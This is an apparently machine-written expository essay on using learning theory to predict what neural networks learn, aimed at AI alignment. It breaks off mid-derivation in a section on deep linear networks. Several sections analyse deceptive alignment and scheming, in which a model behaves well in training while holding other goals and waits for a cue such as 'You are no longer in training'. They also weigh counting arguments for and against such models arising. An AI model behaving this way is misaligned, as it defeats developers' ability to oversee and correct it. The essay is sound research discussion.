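# Predicting neural network behaviour from learning theory for AI alignment

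## What it means to predict a neural network from theory

Predicting a neural network from learning theory means trying to derive mathematically what the network will learn from its data, when it will learn it and how it will behave on new inputs. Physicists, statisticians and computer scientists have worked on parts of this problem for decades, out of scientific interest or to make training cheaper. Some AI alignment researchers now work on it too, because a developer who could derive a model's behaviour from its training recipe could reject a dangerous recipe before running it. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment as the problem of ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants it to do.

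### The parts of a derivation

A neural network is a function $f(x;\theta)$. Here $x$ is the input, say an image or a stretch of text, and $\theta$ is the list of adjustable numbers inside the network, its weights. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. The data are $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ from some source that nobody can write down exactly, and the loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ measures how badly the network's outputs fit those examples. Training begins from random weights (the initialisation) and then repeats one small update, gradient descent:

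$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so the update moves the weights the opposite way, by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta$. Engineers usually compute the gradient on a small random batch of examples at each step, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

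A network with one weight, $f(x;\theta)=\theta x$, illustrates what a prediction would look like. Suppose it is trained by gradient descent on a single example, $x=2$ with $y=6$, using the loss $\tfrac12(\theta x-y)^2$, a starting weight of $\theta=0$ and a learning rate of $\eta=0.1$. The initial gradient is $(\theta x-y)x=-12$, so the first step takes the weight to 1.2, and the next takes it to 1.92. Every update multiplies the remaining distance to the solution $\theta=3$ by $1-\eta x^2=0.6$. After $t$ steps, therefore, $\theta=3(1-0.6^t)$, which is about 2.98 after ten steps. This can be worked out before training starts. The research programme attempts something similar for networks in which the gradient for each weight depends on all the other weights.

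Generalisation is how well the trained network does on inputs outside its training set. If those inputs come from the same source as the training data, a held-out test set gives a good estimate of the average error. Alignment researchers worry more about off-distribution behaviour, which is what the network does on inputs unlike anything in training.

There is another picture of training, which drops the step-by-step path altogether. A Bayesian statistician starts with a prior $\varphi(\theta)$, a spread of plausibility over all possible weights, and lets the data reweight it. After $n$ examples with average loss $\ell_n(\theta)$, the posterior probability of a region of weights is proportional to the integral of $e^{-n\ell_n(\theta)}\varphi(\theta)$ over that region. Both the loss and the size of the region count. Suppose one region holds 1% of the prior at a loss of 0.02 throughout, and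 another holds 0.01% of the prior at a loss of 0.01. With 100 examples the posterior favours the larger, less accurate region by about 37 to 1. With 1,000 examples it favours the smaller, more accurate one by about 220 to 1. (Real regions do not have a constant loss, and singular learning theory, SLT, replaces this crude arithmetic with a proper formula.)

Results are often easier to prove for Bayesian learning than for SGD, but no laboratory trains a large network by Bayesian inference. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that the weights SGD finds are not necessarily the most probable under the posterior. A reviewer of the 2023 agenda *Towards Developmental Interpretability* called the relation between the two a missing piece of the theory, since ideal Bayesian inference is computationally intractable and SGD is not.

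### Theorems, predictions, laws and explanations

People use the word "theory" here for at least four different things, and a reader who confuses them will greatly overestimate or underestimate what the field can do.

A theorem follows from its assumptions and needs no experiment. The standard example concerns width, the number of neurons per layer. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 result by Jacot and colleagues. As the width grows without bound, under the usual scaling of the initial weights, the network's internal representations barely change during training (the lazy regime), and the network behaves like a model that is linear in its weights. Because this result is about the limit, it guarantees nothing about a network 500 neurons wide without a bound on the error.

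A theoretical prediction is a number or curve computed before the measurement, so the measurement can show that it is wrong. For networks that are linear in their weights, there are formulas for the expected test error on a chosen target function, given the structure of the input data. Simon and colleagues report close agreement between these formulas and experiments on linearised networks. For ordinary networks, which adapt their internal features to the data, the same calculation often overestimates how many examples they need. These errors come from assuming that a given finite network is close enough to the infinite-width limit, and they don't contradict the theorem about that limit.

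An empirical law instead starts with measurements, which its formula then summarises. Scaling laws are the best-known example. Within a family of architectures, test loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute. If the exponent for model size were 0.1, a model ten times larger would have about 79% of the loss. These laws give good forecasts, but nobody can yet reliably derive the exponents from the properties of the dataset and the architecture, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge. Without a derivation, it is hard to know where a law will stop holding.

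Some theoretical results explain behaviour that researchers have already observed. In 2020 Papyan and colleagues reported that late in training, a classifier's last hidden layer clusters the examples of each class tightly around their average, and the class averages sit at the corners of a regular simplex (an equilateral triangle for three classes, a regular tetrahedron for four). Theorists later showed that this arrangement, called neural collapse, minimises the sum of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and a small weight-decay penalty on large weights. This explanation is weaker evidence for the theory behind it than a successful forecast would have been, because the theorists already knew what result they had to obtain.

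Results can move from one of these categories to another. In the one-weight example, the curvature of the loss is $x^2=4$, and a learning rate above 0.5 makes the factor $1-4\eta$ drop below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last. In general, gradient descent on a quadratic loss is stable only while the curvature stays below $2/\eta$. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues observed that when real networks are trained on the full dataset at every step, their largest curvature rises to roughly this value, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01, and then hovers around it. This was at first an empirical law, but a later derivation explained the hovering, and by 2025 there were quantitative predictions of the weights' trajectory that Simon and colleagues describe as closely matching experiment. There is still no quantitative explanation of why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

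### Why equal training scores leave the question open

The functions $3x$ and $1.5x^2$ both fit the training example from earlier, since both give 6 at $x=2$, but at $x=10$ they give 30 and 150. More data does not, in principle, prevent this kind of disagreement. For any finite list of inputs, we can add to a function a term that is zero on every input in the list and as large as we like elsewhere. This is still true if the list includes the test inputs.

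Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues base their case for theory on underspecification in neural networks, which means that the training data do not single out one solution. Two networks can perform equally well on the training set and still diverge on new inputs. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that this divergence comes from differences in the networks' internal algorithms and representations. Since the data alone do not determine the solution, it also depends on the inductive bias, which is the tendency of an architecture and training method to select some of the functions that fit the data over others.

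Underspecification is a particular concern for alignment researchers because most current alignment methods work on the data. Developers fine-tune a model on examples of good conduct, or train it on human preferences between answers, and hope that the right internal structure results. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe this as an indirect form of programming. They add that even a dataset whose unique best solution is the aligned one may not be enough, since training may settle on a simpler solution with slightly higher loss. The most troubling case of underspecification is deceptive alignment, where a model with other goals behaves well in training because it expects good behaviour to serve those goals. Such a model could look the same as an honest one on the training data.

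Testing alone therefore cannot settle how a model generalises, but theory may not be able to either. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues respond to two objections to pursuing a theoretical understanding. The first is that empirical methods have sufficed so far. They compare this to the history of the steam engine, which engineers developed by tinkering until rising pressures and temperatures caused fatal accidents, after which safety required thermodynamics. The comparison seems apt but somewhat worrying, because the accidents came first. The second objection is that the necessary understanding is out of reach. They point to the interpretable structure that researchers have already found inside large language models, but concede that the degree of understanding safety requires may well be intractable. That concession seems right, and no published work has yet shown that such understanding is achievable.

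### Why it might work, and what stands in the way

The best reason for optimism is that researchers can observe so much of the system directly. Unlike neuroscientists, who have to infer the rules by which a brain changes, deep learning researchers write the update rule themselves. They can also record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value at every step, then change one setting and repeat the whole run. Simon and colleagues argue that few fast-moving sciences offer comparable access to their governing equations.

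On their account, the obstacle is complexity, which has two sources. One is the dynamics. The equations are nonlinear, they couple enormous numbers of weights, and their behaviour depends in subtle ways on settings such as the learning rate, so knowing the rule for a single step does not give a formula for a million steps. The usual way around this is to predict macroscopic statistics instead of individual weights. These are single numbers, such as the test loss, that summarise many weights or examples.

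The data are arguably the worse problem. Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem shows that no single learning strategy generalises on arbitrary data. Deep learning must therefore work because natural images and text have some special structure, and a theory of generalisation has to describe that structure. No one has a simple mathematical characterisation of it, even though researchers can inspect every training example.

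Simon and colleagues compare their subject to physics, mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering the internal mechanisms of trained networks) to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They consider the physics farther from the psychology than the biology is. Alignment worries are mostly about goals, so a theory could predict the test loss to three decimal places without resolving any of them.

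### From infinite width to learning mechanics

The infinite-width results reached alignment researchers quickly. A 2019 review on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, concluded that the work was not yet directly useful for alignment and was valuable for its conceptual clarity. By 2022, a "science of deep learning" agenda on the same site had the more ambitious goal of predicting specific capabilities before a model is trained, from easier cases such as two-digit addition to harder ones such as deception. The initial aim was to make decent educated guesses, and verbal models were acceptable as long as they predicted well.

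*Towards Developmental Interpretability* followed in 2023 and grew out of a meeting between alignment researchers and specialists in SLT. It proposed to understand a network by studying the phase transitions in its training, which are comparatively sudden changes from one kind of solution to another. Developmental biologists similarly study an organism through the key stages of its growth. The hope was to detect a dangerous capability as it formed and stop the training run. The paper also listed ways the agenda could fail, including the possibility that most of the important structure in a network might form gradually, with no transition to detect.

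The 2026 paper by Simon and colleagues names the wider field learning mechanics and describes the SLT community as pursuing the same goal with different tools. It lists seven desiderata for the theory, which should be fundamental (it starts from a first-principles description of training), mathematical (its claims are unambiguous and quantitative, which rules out verbal models), predictive (simple, repeatable measurements confirm its claims), comprehensive (it covers the training process, hidden representations and final weights in one picture, without describing everything), intuitive (it puts simple insight before technical complexity), useful (engineers and AI safety researchers can build on it) and humble (it is explicit about where it breaks down).

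The last of these matters for alignment. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail in many small-scale, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple picture of the typical case. They prefer accurate average-case predictions to rigorous worst-case bounds. That trade-off is sensible for a physicist, but much less clearly so for someone worried about a single catastrophic output.

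### Who is working on it

Several organisations now pursue this research with alignment as the stated purpose, and one fund pays for it.

- Timaeus began with SLT and developmental interpretability, as Timaeus put it at its founding, and by its own later account Timaeus has scaled SLT-derived techniques to models with billions of parameters.
- ARC, the Alignment Research Center, works on mechanistic estimates, which means computing statistics of a network's outputs from its weights instead of running it on sampled inputs.
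- Principia, a London group under Andrew Saxe, studies toy models simple enough to solve, with the aim of deriving testable predictions relevant to safety.
- PIRAMID is a research division of Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS; PrincInt set it up to put interpretability on foundations from statistical physics.
- Resolution runs a portfolio of theoretical and empirical bets on aligning superintelligence, without expecting full guarantees.
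- The Alignment Project is a fund, launched in 2025, which according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute).

Researchers from Timaeus and UK AISI's alignment team launched Resolution in June under the name Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). The founders renamed it two weeks later because a formal verification startup already had that name (Irving, *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). Coefficient Giving awarded Resolution a $160 million grant, of which $108 million is a base grant and the rest is conditional on hiring and computing needs (Resolution, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* describes Resolution as having merged with Timaeus, so the two may no longer be separate groups.

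The Alignment Project's applications are closed, and UK AISI considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026. The Alignment Project supports learning theory along with other fields, including economics and cognitive science. One of its grants is very close to this subject. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a project by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford on an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, so that researchers could anticipate which solution training will reach. Silverstein and Ganguli also plan to test whether such an optimiser can steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones.

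## What a theorem would have to say to help with alignment

Silverstein and Ganguli are planning an optimiser with a known probability distribution over the solutions it can reach. Alignment researchers could use such a result almost directly, because it would give the probability that training ends in a bad solution. A typical theorem in learning theory instead bounds average test error or speed of convergence, and someone then has to argue that the bound is relevant to deception or to a single catastrophic output. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* lists problems that the institute would like theorists to work on, and it is a good guide to which results would be more useful. Nearly all the problems concern which function training selects, when abilities appear, how small models relate to large ones, how data affects behaviour, how likely rare outputs are, whether oversight methods converge, or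 what no method can achieve.

### Theorems about what training produces

A theorem about selection would identify, for a given architecture, optimiser and dataset, which function training picks out of all those that fit the data. This would answer the worry about underspecification. Such theorems exist for very simple models. For example, suppose a model with two weights, $f(x)=\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$, is trained on a single example, $x=(1,2)$ with $y=5$. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit it, including $(5,0)$, $(0,2.5)$ and $(1,2)$. Every gradient of the squared error is a multiple of $(1,2)$, so gradient descent from zero moves only along that direction and ends at $(1,2)$, the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. On the new input $(1,0)$, this solution gives 1, while the other two give 5 and 0.

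The result requires a model that is linear in its weights, a squared loss, weights that start at zero and a small enough learning rate. Simon and colleagues list as an open question whether training a deep network minimises any precise notion of complexity among the functions with low loss. Theorists have precisely characterised such a bias towards low complexity only in highly specific settings.

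A developer who wants to stop a run before a dangerous ability forms needs a theorem about timing, such as "with these data statistics and this training recipe, ability A appears before step $t$ and ability B does not". AISI asks which patterns in the data a network will learn, in what order and at what scale, and whether some abilities have critical periods, as vision does in young animals. The nearest existing results are exact solutions for deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinearity between them. These solutions describe when a network learns each correlation in its data. AISI knows of no prior work on the corresponding question for goals, which is whether training passes through distinct phases with different internal objectives.

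Developers also worry about dangers that show up only in models too expensive to experiment on. A useful theorem would bound the error in extrapolating from small models, for example $|S(N)-g(S(n))|\le\varepsilon$, where $S$ is some statistic, $n$ is a small model size, $N$ is a large one and $g$ is a known formula. The closest thing in use is the maximal update parameterisation (μP), a rule for scaling a network's settings with its width. Under μP, the learning rate is $\eta=\eta_0\cdot\text{width}^{c}$, where the exponent $c$ comes from theory and $\eta_0$ from experiments on small models. If $c$ is −1, a rate of 0.008 tuned at width 256 becomes 0.0005 at width 4,096. Simon and colleagues report that settings tuned this way stay close to optimal in large models, but the theory is asymptotic and does not fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use. The statistic μP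 extrapolates is also the best learning rate, which is not what most concerns alignment researchers.

Then there is data. Someone adds or removes a batch of documents, and a behaviour changes that nobody meant to touch. Statisticians have long had a formula for small changes of this kind, the influence function. If $\hat\theta$ minimises the average loss and $H$ is the curvature of that loss at $\hat\theta$, then giving example $i$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the minimum by about

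$$\Delta\hat\theta\approx-\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)$$

Suppose the model is one number fitted to 100 measurements by least squares, so that $\hat\theta$ is their average, which is 3. Dropping a measurement of 10 corresponds to $\epsilon=-0.01$. The gradient is $3-10=-7$ and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts a change of −0.07. The true change is −0.0707.

The derivation assumes a single minimum that curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks violate this assumption because many weight settings give the same function, so $H$ has no inverse. Susceptibilities, a related quantity from SLT, are one way round this problem. AISI also lists the difficulty that some behaviours may appear only when two kinds of data are present together, and a derivative taken one example at a time would miss them.

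### Theorems about rare outputs, oversight and impossibility

A model might pass every test its developer can run and still do something terrible once in a hundred million uses. A theorem addressing this risk would show that $\Pr_{x\sim Q}[f(x;\theta)\in H]\le\delta$, where $Q$ is the distribution of inputs in deployment and $H$ is now the set of harmful outputs. It assumes that someone can describe $Q$. ARC's mechanistic methods aim to estimate this probability, not bound it. AISI asks for a bound on the chance that a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safety training) remains after a model has learned to check its own output, and says it knows of no prior work on this question.

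Oversight methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, raise a different problem. The designers of debate try to prove that honesty is the best strategy at equilibrium, where neither debater gains by changing strategy alone. As AISI points out, such a proof gives safety only if training gets close enough to the equilibrium, and it may not. For example, if one player chooses $x$ to make the product $xy$ small while the other chooses $y$ to make it large, the equilibrium is $x=y=0$. If both take simultaneous gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1.01}$, so after 100 steps they are about 64% farther away than when they started.

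In zero-sum games where each player's payoff is a concave function of that player's own strategy, the average of play over time provably approaches equilibrium under suitable learning rules. Two debating language models are far from meeting this concavity condition, and AISI asks whether theorists can derive a critical learning rate that would guarantee convergence to an honest equilibrium.

Impossibility theorems would stop people relying on a method that cannot work. They have the form "for every learner in this class, there is a situation meeting these assumptions in which it fails", modelled on Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem. AISI would like a more specific result about human values. Suppose that what people care about depends on facts the system never observes directly, and that it has only partial observations and a few human judgements to learn from. If two reward functions would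 produce exactly the same observations and judgements, the system cannot tell them apart, however much data it gets. If one gives an action a value of +1 and the other gives it −1, any estimate of that value is off by at least 1 for at least one of the two functions. As a fallback, AISI suggests proving upper and lower bounds on the reward that are tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions.

### Turning a claim about deception into a formal statement

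"Training will not produce a deceptively aligned model" sounds like something one could prove or refute. To try, let $A$ be the whole recipe (architecture, optimiser and settings), $D$ the dataset, and $s$ the random seed that fixes the initial weights and the order of the batches. Training returns the weights $A(D,s)$. If $\mathrm{Dec}$ is the set of all weight settings that count as deceptively aligned, the claim becomes

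$$\Pr_s\big[A(D,s)\in\mathrm{Dec}\big]\le\delta$$

for some small $\delta$. The trouble is now all inside $\mathrm{Dec}$. We know how to measure a model's training loss, but not its goals or its reasons for behaving well.

One way to define "goal" is as an objective represented inside the network, together with a search for outputs that score well on it. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) gives a reason to distrust this definition. Its example is a hospital planning system that asks a language model for many possible operation plans, runs each through a classifier that estimates the odds of a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. With enough candidate plans, the system would find ones that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than start scheming against lawyers.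 The system has an explicit inner objective, but that objective is a poor guide to what it does.

Belrose and Pope prefer to treat a goal as a compact description of behaviour, a view they call goal reductionism. That suggests a definition with no psychology in it:

$$\mathrm{Dec}'=\big\{\theta:\ \mathcal{L}_P(\theta)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ \Pr_{x\sim Q}[f(x;\theta)\in H]\ge p\big\}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_P$ is the average loss on inputs from the training distribution $P$. This set also contains models that are merely confused by unfamiliar inputs. That does no harm to a guarantee, since ruling out more than deception is fine. But the set is also too small. With $p$ at one in ten thousand, a model that waits for a cue found in one input per million is not in it, and waiting for a cue is exactly what we would expect a deceptive model to do. Lowering $p$ helps, at the price of a harder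 theorem. Someone also has to write down $Q$, which includes situations that have not happened yet.

AISI proposes a measurable "deceptive-goal indicator" that correlates with a concealed objective. Such an indicator would be very useful, but it is weaker than a definition and could not replace $\mathrm{Dec}$ in a proof, because a correlation found in models that researchers can check may not hold in models they can't.

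Even if all of this were settled, the statement would still depend on how often training lands in each region. The random seed induces a measure $\mu$ over functions, which gives the probability that training lands in any given set of them. If $\mathrm{Fit}$ is the set of functions with low training loss, we want to know $\mu(\mathrm{Dec})/\mu(\mathrm{Fit})$. No one knows $\mu$ for a large network, and informal arguments about deception tend to rely on a guess instead.

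### Why the choice of measure decides the answer

The best-known guess is in Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. His "schemer" is roughly the deceptively aligned model described above. In the strict version of his counting argument, as Belrose and Pope quote it, a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to get high reward in training, while a schemer can get it with almost any goal. So there are "more" schemers, and other things equal we should expect SGD to select one. Carlsmith puts more trust in a vaguer version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantive weight. He grants that this version is not especially principled.

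Belrose and Pope answer with a parody in which SGD should select a network that overfits, because networks that generalise must do something specific on unseen inputs, whereas networks that overfit can do almost anything, so there are "more" that overfit. In their example of four-digit addition, there are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are $19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}$ functions from pairs to sums. A training set of 992 problems leaves $19{,}999^{99{,}999{,}008}$ of them with perfect training accuracy. If all of these were equally likely, the trained network would get each unseen problem right with probability 1 in 19,999, but real networks trained on this task do generalise.

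Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly. Belrose and Pope describe experiments in which Goldstein and colleagues rewarded a network for doing badly on held-out data. The resulting "poisoned" networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary SGD reached 98.5%, even though it often passed close to poisoned solutions. The uniform measure over functions is therefore the wrong model of training, and any argument that relies on it fails.

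The deeper problem is that "uniform" has no meaning until someone specifies what the distribution is uniform over. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if you choose the chord's two endpoints uniformly on the circle, 1/2 if you choose a point uniformly along a radius and draw the chord through it perpendicular to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint uniformly inside the circle.

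Defenders of the counting argument have a good answer to the parody: they never meant to count functions. In the discussion beneath Belrose and Pope's essay, several people argue that one should count programs or weight settings, and that simple functions correspond to more of these. For example, let a program be a string of 20 bits, where any unused bits can take any value. A general rule that needs 5 bits then corresponds to $2^{15}=32{,}768$ strings. Suppose 200 lookup tables also fit the training data and each needs 15 bits. Each table then corresponds to 32 strings, for a total of 6,400. The rule is only 1 of the 201 functions that fit the data, but it accounts for 84% of the strings.

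This measure predicts generalisation, and it can also be applied to scheming. Suppose the intended goal takes 12 of the 20 bits to specify, which leaves 8 free and gives 256 strings. A schemer can have any goal, so its goal uses up no bits, but it needs machinery for working out that it is in training and how to respond. If the machinery takes 8 bits, there are 4,096 schemer strings and schemers are favoured by 16 to 1. If it takes 16 bits, there are only 16 schemer strings and the intended goal is favoured by 16 to 1. The conclusion depends on two description lengths that nobody has measured, in a programming language that may look nothing like a neural network. Carlsmith himself complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about which notion of simplicity is meant and how SGD selects for it.

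Belrose and Pope also think the actual biases of networks count against scheming. For example, networks tend to prefer functions whose outputs change slowly as the inputs change, and a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. This is the right sort of argument, because it is about $\mu$, but it is weak. Theorists have derived that preference only for special cases, and whether a change in input counts as small for a large language model depends on how the model represents it. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. This gives a value for $\delta$, but it is a degree of belief they have not derived.

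The parody is also limited because, unlike an overfitted network, a schemer gives right answers on a test set, at least if the test looks like training. Good generalisation on ordinary tests therefore doesn't distinguish a schemer from a network with the intended goals. Evidence about unintended goals would be more direct, and a commenter in the same discussion cites a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained a game-playing agent on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to go right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this, although astronomically many stranger policies would also have fitted those episodes. This is encouraging for agents too weak to model their own training, but it is little evidence about agents that can.

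### Why the classical bounds do not serve

Classical learning theory has a way of avoiding the question of $\mu$ altogether. Instead of asking which function training selects, it bounds the error of every function at once. These are uniform-convergence bounds. In the simplest version there is a finite class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions and $n$ training examples drawn independently from one source. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class satisfies

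$$\big|\text{true error}-\text{training error}\big|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{F}|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 functions, 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is about 0.01, so whatever function training picks, its error on new data is within one percentage point of its training error. For a network with a million 16-bit weights, which is small by current standards, the class has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ members and the right-hand side is about 10.5. An error rate can never exceed 1, so this bound is true but gives no information, and theorists call it vacuous. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 555 million examples.

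Cleverer ways of measuring the size of the class do not rescue this, and the poisoned networks show why. They belong to the same class as the good ones, they fit the training data almost perfectly, and they are close to chance on the test. Any bound that holds for every network in the class must hold for them, so it can't be smaller than about 0.47. A useful bound has to treat different functions differently. Compression bounds and their relatives, the PAC-Bayes bounds, do this by giving a better guarantee to functions that have a short description under a code fixed in advance. If the trained network in the example compressed to 1,000 bits, the bound would fall to about 0.08. Such results are not always vacuous, then, but they bring the inductive bias back in, because someone still has to explain why training finds compressible networks. (Which measures of complexity track test error in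 practice is a matter for experiment.)

A worse defect for alignment, which would remain even if the bounds were perfectly tight, is that they assume test data come from the same distribution as training data. A deceptively aligned model that behaves well on everything resembling its training data has low training error and equally low error on that distribution, so it satisfies the theorem.

One can relax the assumption a little. If no input is more than $K$ times as likely in deployment as in training, the error in deployment is at most $K$ times the error on the training distribution. With $K=5$, an error of 1% can grow to at most 5%. But if an input that can occur in deployment, such as "You are no longer in training", had no chance of appearing in training, $K$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

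### How strong a guarantee to ask for

People who agree about all this still disagree about what to try to prove. The most ambitious programme is Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. *Theory*, part of an online survey of AI safety research, describes the agenda's aim as a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and the AIs we want. It would define what it means for two agents to be aligned and set formal requirements for a training setup that would produce an aligned one. A central tool is the regret bound. Regret is the total reward an agent misses by not knowing its environment from the start. If regret after $T$ steps is at most $10\sqrt{T}$, the average loss per step is at most 0.1 after ten thousand steps and 0.01 after a million, so the agent eventually does about as well as if it had known the environment from the start.

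That kind of learning requires the agent to survive its mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 possible passwords and one wrong guess locks the system for good. Without a hint, any learner that guesses locks the system with probability 0.999, and its regret then grows in proportion to $T$. This literature calls such irreversible states traps, and many alignment worries are about them. AISI asks for an algorithm whose regret stays sublinear (its average loss per step shrinks to zero) even with traps, and even when the true environment is not among the hypotheses the agent considers. The password example shows that such a result will need a further assumption, perhaps advice from a human who already knows where the traps are. The agenda is also far from present systems. AISI still lists guarantees for agents that could run on real hardware as a goal, which suggests that its current guarantees don't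 cover them.

AIXI Labs, a new safety organisation, studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. The founders say they would study efficient, provably correct algorithms if any existed for environments this general, but they consider requiring worst-case efficiency too restrictive. They criticise textbook reinforcement learning for assuming that environments contain no traps, which are states an agent can't recover from. They also argue that even if we understood perfectly how networks generalise, we would still have to choose the right generalisation, a point that applies to everyone else in this field.

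Theorems about AIXI apply to real models only if agents trained to pursue reward over long periods become more like AIXI as they grow more capable. AIXI Labs admits that this claim needs to be made more rigorous, and a commenter on the announcement doubts it altogether. The commenter argues that one can in theory define a sequence of agents that converges to AIXI, but that developers treat reward as a signal of what they want and choose training methods that keep the signal working, such as pretraining followed by short episodes that are easy to judge. I find this objection persuasive as far as it goes.

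Some researchers drawn to SLT hope to prove a limit on how far a neural network's goals can differ from a human's. Brains and neural networks both learn from data, so a general enough theory might cover both and provide such a limit, which would be an alignment guarantee. The proposal requires less philosophy of ideal agents than Kosoy's agenda, but it depends on much science that does not exist yet: a detailed model of how brains learn, an extension of SLT to reinforcement learning, and a way to compare goals between systems that may represent the world differently.

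Simon and colleagues instead prefer average-case predictions and give up the guarantee. In their account, classical theory produced clean guarantees for simple models, but deep networks trained and generalised better than those guarantees could explain. Average-case predictions stay closer to the networks people train, but they leave out rare cases. If a method makes all but one in a million answers honest, a model that gives ten million answers a day will still give ten dishonest ones. An adversary who can search for the bad inputs will get dishonest answers much more often than that.

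How strong a theorem needs to be depends on the decision it informs. For a developer choosing between two training recipes, an average-case prediction of which one more often produces a model with bad tendencies would be enough, provided it came with a reliable error estimate. Such a prediction would not be enough for a system that could cause a disaster with one action, but engineers can limit the damage that the remaining errors do. AISI asks whether developers could restrict what a system is able to do in the failing cases, check candidate actions before the system takes them, or let it abstain when its uncertainty is high. An average-case theorem might support a stronger conclusion when combined with a limit of this kind.

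### Tests for a useful theorem

However strong a theorem is, a developer should rely on it only if its assumptions can be checked. A developer can check that the learning rate is below 0.5 or that the initial weights are zero, but can check that deployment inputs come from $Q$ only for inputs that have already arrived. A theorem that assumes the model has no hidden goal assumes what we wanted to prove.

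The theorem must also give a number that rules something out. A bound of 10.5 on an error rate fails because an error rate can't exceed 1. A result that holds for all sufficiently wide networks also fails if it doesn't specify how wide. A rough number is often enough. A proof that a training recipe produces deceptive models in at most 5% of runs would be more than anyone can prove today, though a 5% rate would still be far too high.

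The quantity a theorem predicts has to matter for safety, or there must be an argument connecting it to one that does. μP would not meet this requirement even if theorists proved a firm error bound for it at the widths people use, because we can't infer anything about a model's goals from its best learning rate. Proofs about debate meet it, since they concern honesty, but they leave open whether training reaches the equilibrium.

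Finally, the theorem must hold for the training method in use. The two-weight result above is exact for gradient descent from zero on a linear model, but developers train nonlinear networks using small random batches, momentum (which carries part of each update over into the next) and normalisation layers that rescale a network's internal signals. AISI lists these among the practices that theory does not yet account for, and asks for either an explanation of each or reasonable assurance that leaving it out of the theory makes no difference.

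## Predicting the order and timing of learning in solvable networks

Theorists already have a theorem for the timing of learning in deep linear networks, the standard solvable case of learning in stages. A developer could use a theorem of this kind to decide when to stop a training run. Simon and colleagues liken such solvable cases to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom. Both are much simpler than most real systems, but physicists learn from them what to look for in more complex ones.

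### The deep linear network

The simplest version has two layers of weights with no nonlinearity between them:

$$f(x)=W_2W_1x$$

The product of the two matrices is a single matrix, so the network can only represent linear functions. Its training is still nonlinear, because each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's weights. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations for this training process exactly under three assumptions.

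One is gradient flow, which is gradient descent with steps so small that the weights move continuously. The natural unit of time is then $\tau$, one over the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001, $\tau$ is 1,000 steps.

Another assumption is that the inputs are whitened, so their components are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Apart from a constant, the squared loss then depends on the data only through the matrix of correlations between outputs and inputs, $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[yx^\top]$. The singular value decomposition splits $\Sigma$ into modes. Each mode pairs one direction in input space with one direction in output space, and its strength $s$ measures how strongly the data link the two. If the inputs were names of living things and the outputs were their properties, the strongest mode might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

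The last assumption is that the initial weights are small and aligned with the modes. Each mode $k$ starts with its own route through the hidden layer, with a weight $b_k$ in $W_1$ and a weight $c_k$ in $W_2$, and no weights connect one route to another. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12\sum_k(s_k-b_kc_k)^2+\text{constant}$$

No term contains weights from two different modes, so the gradient for one mode doesn't depend on the others, and the modes stay separate throughout training. This reduces a problem with thousands of interacting weights to separate problems with two weights each.

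Take one mode and let $a=bc$ be its strength inside the network, which should grow from a small value $a_0$ to $s$. Gradient flow gives $\tau\,db/dt=c(s-a)$ and $\tau\,dc/dt=b(s-a)$. If $b$ and $c$ start out equal they stay equal, and the product rule then gives

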